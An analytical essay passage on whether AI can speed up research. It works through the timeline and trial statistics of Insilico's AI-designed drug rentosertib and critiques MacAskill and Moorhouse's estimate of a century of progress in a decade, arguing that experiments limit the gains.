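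Insilico announced its choice of molecule in February 2021. A safety trial in 78 healthy people followed, then a small trial in patients. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase III trial, the large kind that regulators usually require before they approve a drug. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug designed with generative AI.

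From February 2021 to September 2026 is about 67 months. With the 18 months of design, the project took about 85 months to reach Phase III. If design had taken the usual three to five years and the rest had taken just as long, the total would have been between 103 and 127 months. AI therefore made the project between 1.2 and 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI had designed the molecule instantly, the project would have been less than twice as fast.

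*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial in patients, in which 71 adults in China took one of three doses or a placebo for up to 12 weeks, or about 4% of the 67 months. Much of the remaining time went on other tasks, including preparing the drug, getting permission, recruiting patients, analysing results and raising money. A fast machine could help with most of these, and a determined government could speed up some of them, as governments did in the war. So *Think Twice* is right that much of the time could be saved.

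But shortening the paperwork would not make the evidence stronger. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while patients on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The difference of 119 millilitres is encouraging, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest improvement that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres.

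Each group had only about 18 people. Suppose individual results vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 200 millilitres. Then the difference between two groups has a standard error of 67 millilitres, and a useless drug would produce a gap of at least 119 millilitres in either direction about one time in 13. Testing three doses also made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. A machine that studied the 71 patients' results for a subjective century would not reduce the uncertainty much, because it comes from having so few patients.

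Whether rentosertib works now depends on Phase III. Trials of this kind for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year.

### A century in a decade

One drug is a small sample, but MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate AI's effect on technological progress in general, taking experiments into account. They conclude that a century's worth of progress in a decade is "more likely than not", with the decade beginning soon after AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. They accept that it might start a few years later if inventions take time to have an effect.

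They start from the observation that discoveries get harder, so progress has stayed roughly steady even though the number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year. They also assume that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Getting a century of progress in a decade would then require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold growth in thinking. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold, a thousand times that requirement.

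The size of this allowance depends on how well thinking can replace laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine thinking, *C*, with physical work and equipment, *P*, to give a total research effort of

*C*<sup>0.7</sup> × *P*<sup>0.3</sup>.

If *C* grows a million-fold and *P* stays the same, research effort grows nearly 16,000-fold. With no new laboratories at all, more thinking always produces more research. Amdahl's law makes the opposite assumption. A project that is 70% thinking and 30% experiments can go at most 3.3 times as fast, however much thinking anyone adds. (The 70% in the footnote is labour's share of research spending, which need not be its share of the time.)

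The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Good design can reduce 1,000 tests to ten tubes but not to nine, so thinking can replace experiments only up to a limit. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar scenario, in which each extra researcher adds less because progress has to wait for experiments that must happen in order. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. That is still more than ten, but they admit that the case "no longer seems clear" once they also allow for discoveries getting harder.

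Proponents are also optimistic because machines could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most useful experiments. Another reason is that people would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and staff them with robots.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is also about average progress. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to make up for slower fields, and they expect less dramatic progress in drug development and high-energy physics. So they could be right about a century of progress in a decade even if very few new drugs reached patients in that time. A commenter on LessWrong's announcement of *Think Twice* doubted that fast fields can speed up the rest, and expected the slowest parts of civilisation to hold it back as it accelerates. How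 much the slow fields matter depends on what people want, because a new cure has to wait for clinical trials even if new theorems arrive quickly.

Genewein and colleagues cite MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth estimates but are more cautious about the results. They warn that even a machine far beyond human level might not be able to use tiny robots to reshape matter at will. In the scenario Kelly quoted, the mail-order proteins were meant to provide that ability.

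New ideas are especially likely to need new experiments, because nobody collected the old data with those ideas in mind. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so hospital records contained a lot about patients' habits and very little about bacteria. Over the decades, pathologists had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in stomachs, and a fast reader of their reports might well have suspected the bacteria long before Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did, around 1980.

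Confirming the suspicion took laboratory work. Marshall and Warren tried to grow the bacteria from patients' samples and failed repeatedly because the laboratory threw the dishes away after two days. In 1982 the dishes stayed in the incubator over a long Easter weekend, and the bacteria grew. Two years later, Marshall drank a culture of them and developed an inflamed stomach within about ten days.

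In that case the idea came decades later than it could have and the crucial experiments took days, so faster thinking would have helped a great deal. A treatment for ageing could easily be the reverse. A machine might think of it in an afternoon, but people would need decades to find out whether it lengthens their lives. A blood test that predicted lifespan might shorten the wait. Researchers could try the test on samples frozen decades ago, if the samples still contain whatever it measures. But they would also have to show that a treatment which improves the test result makes people live longer.
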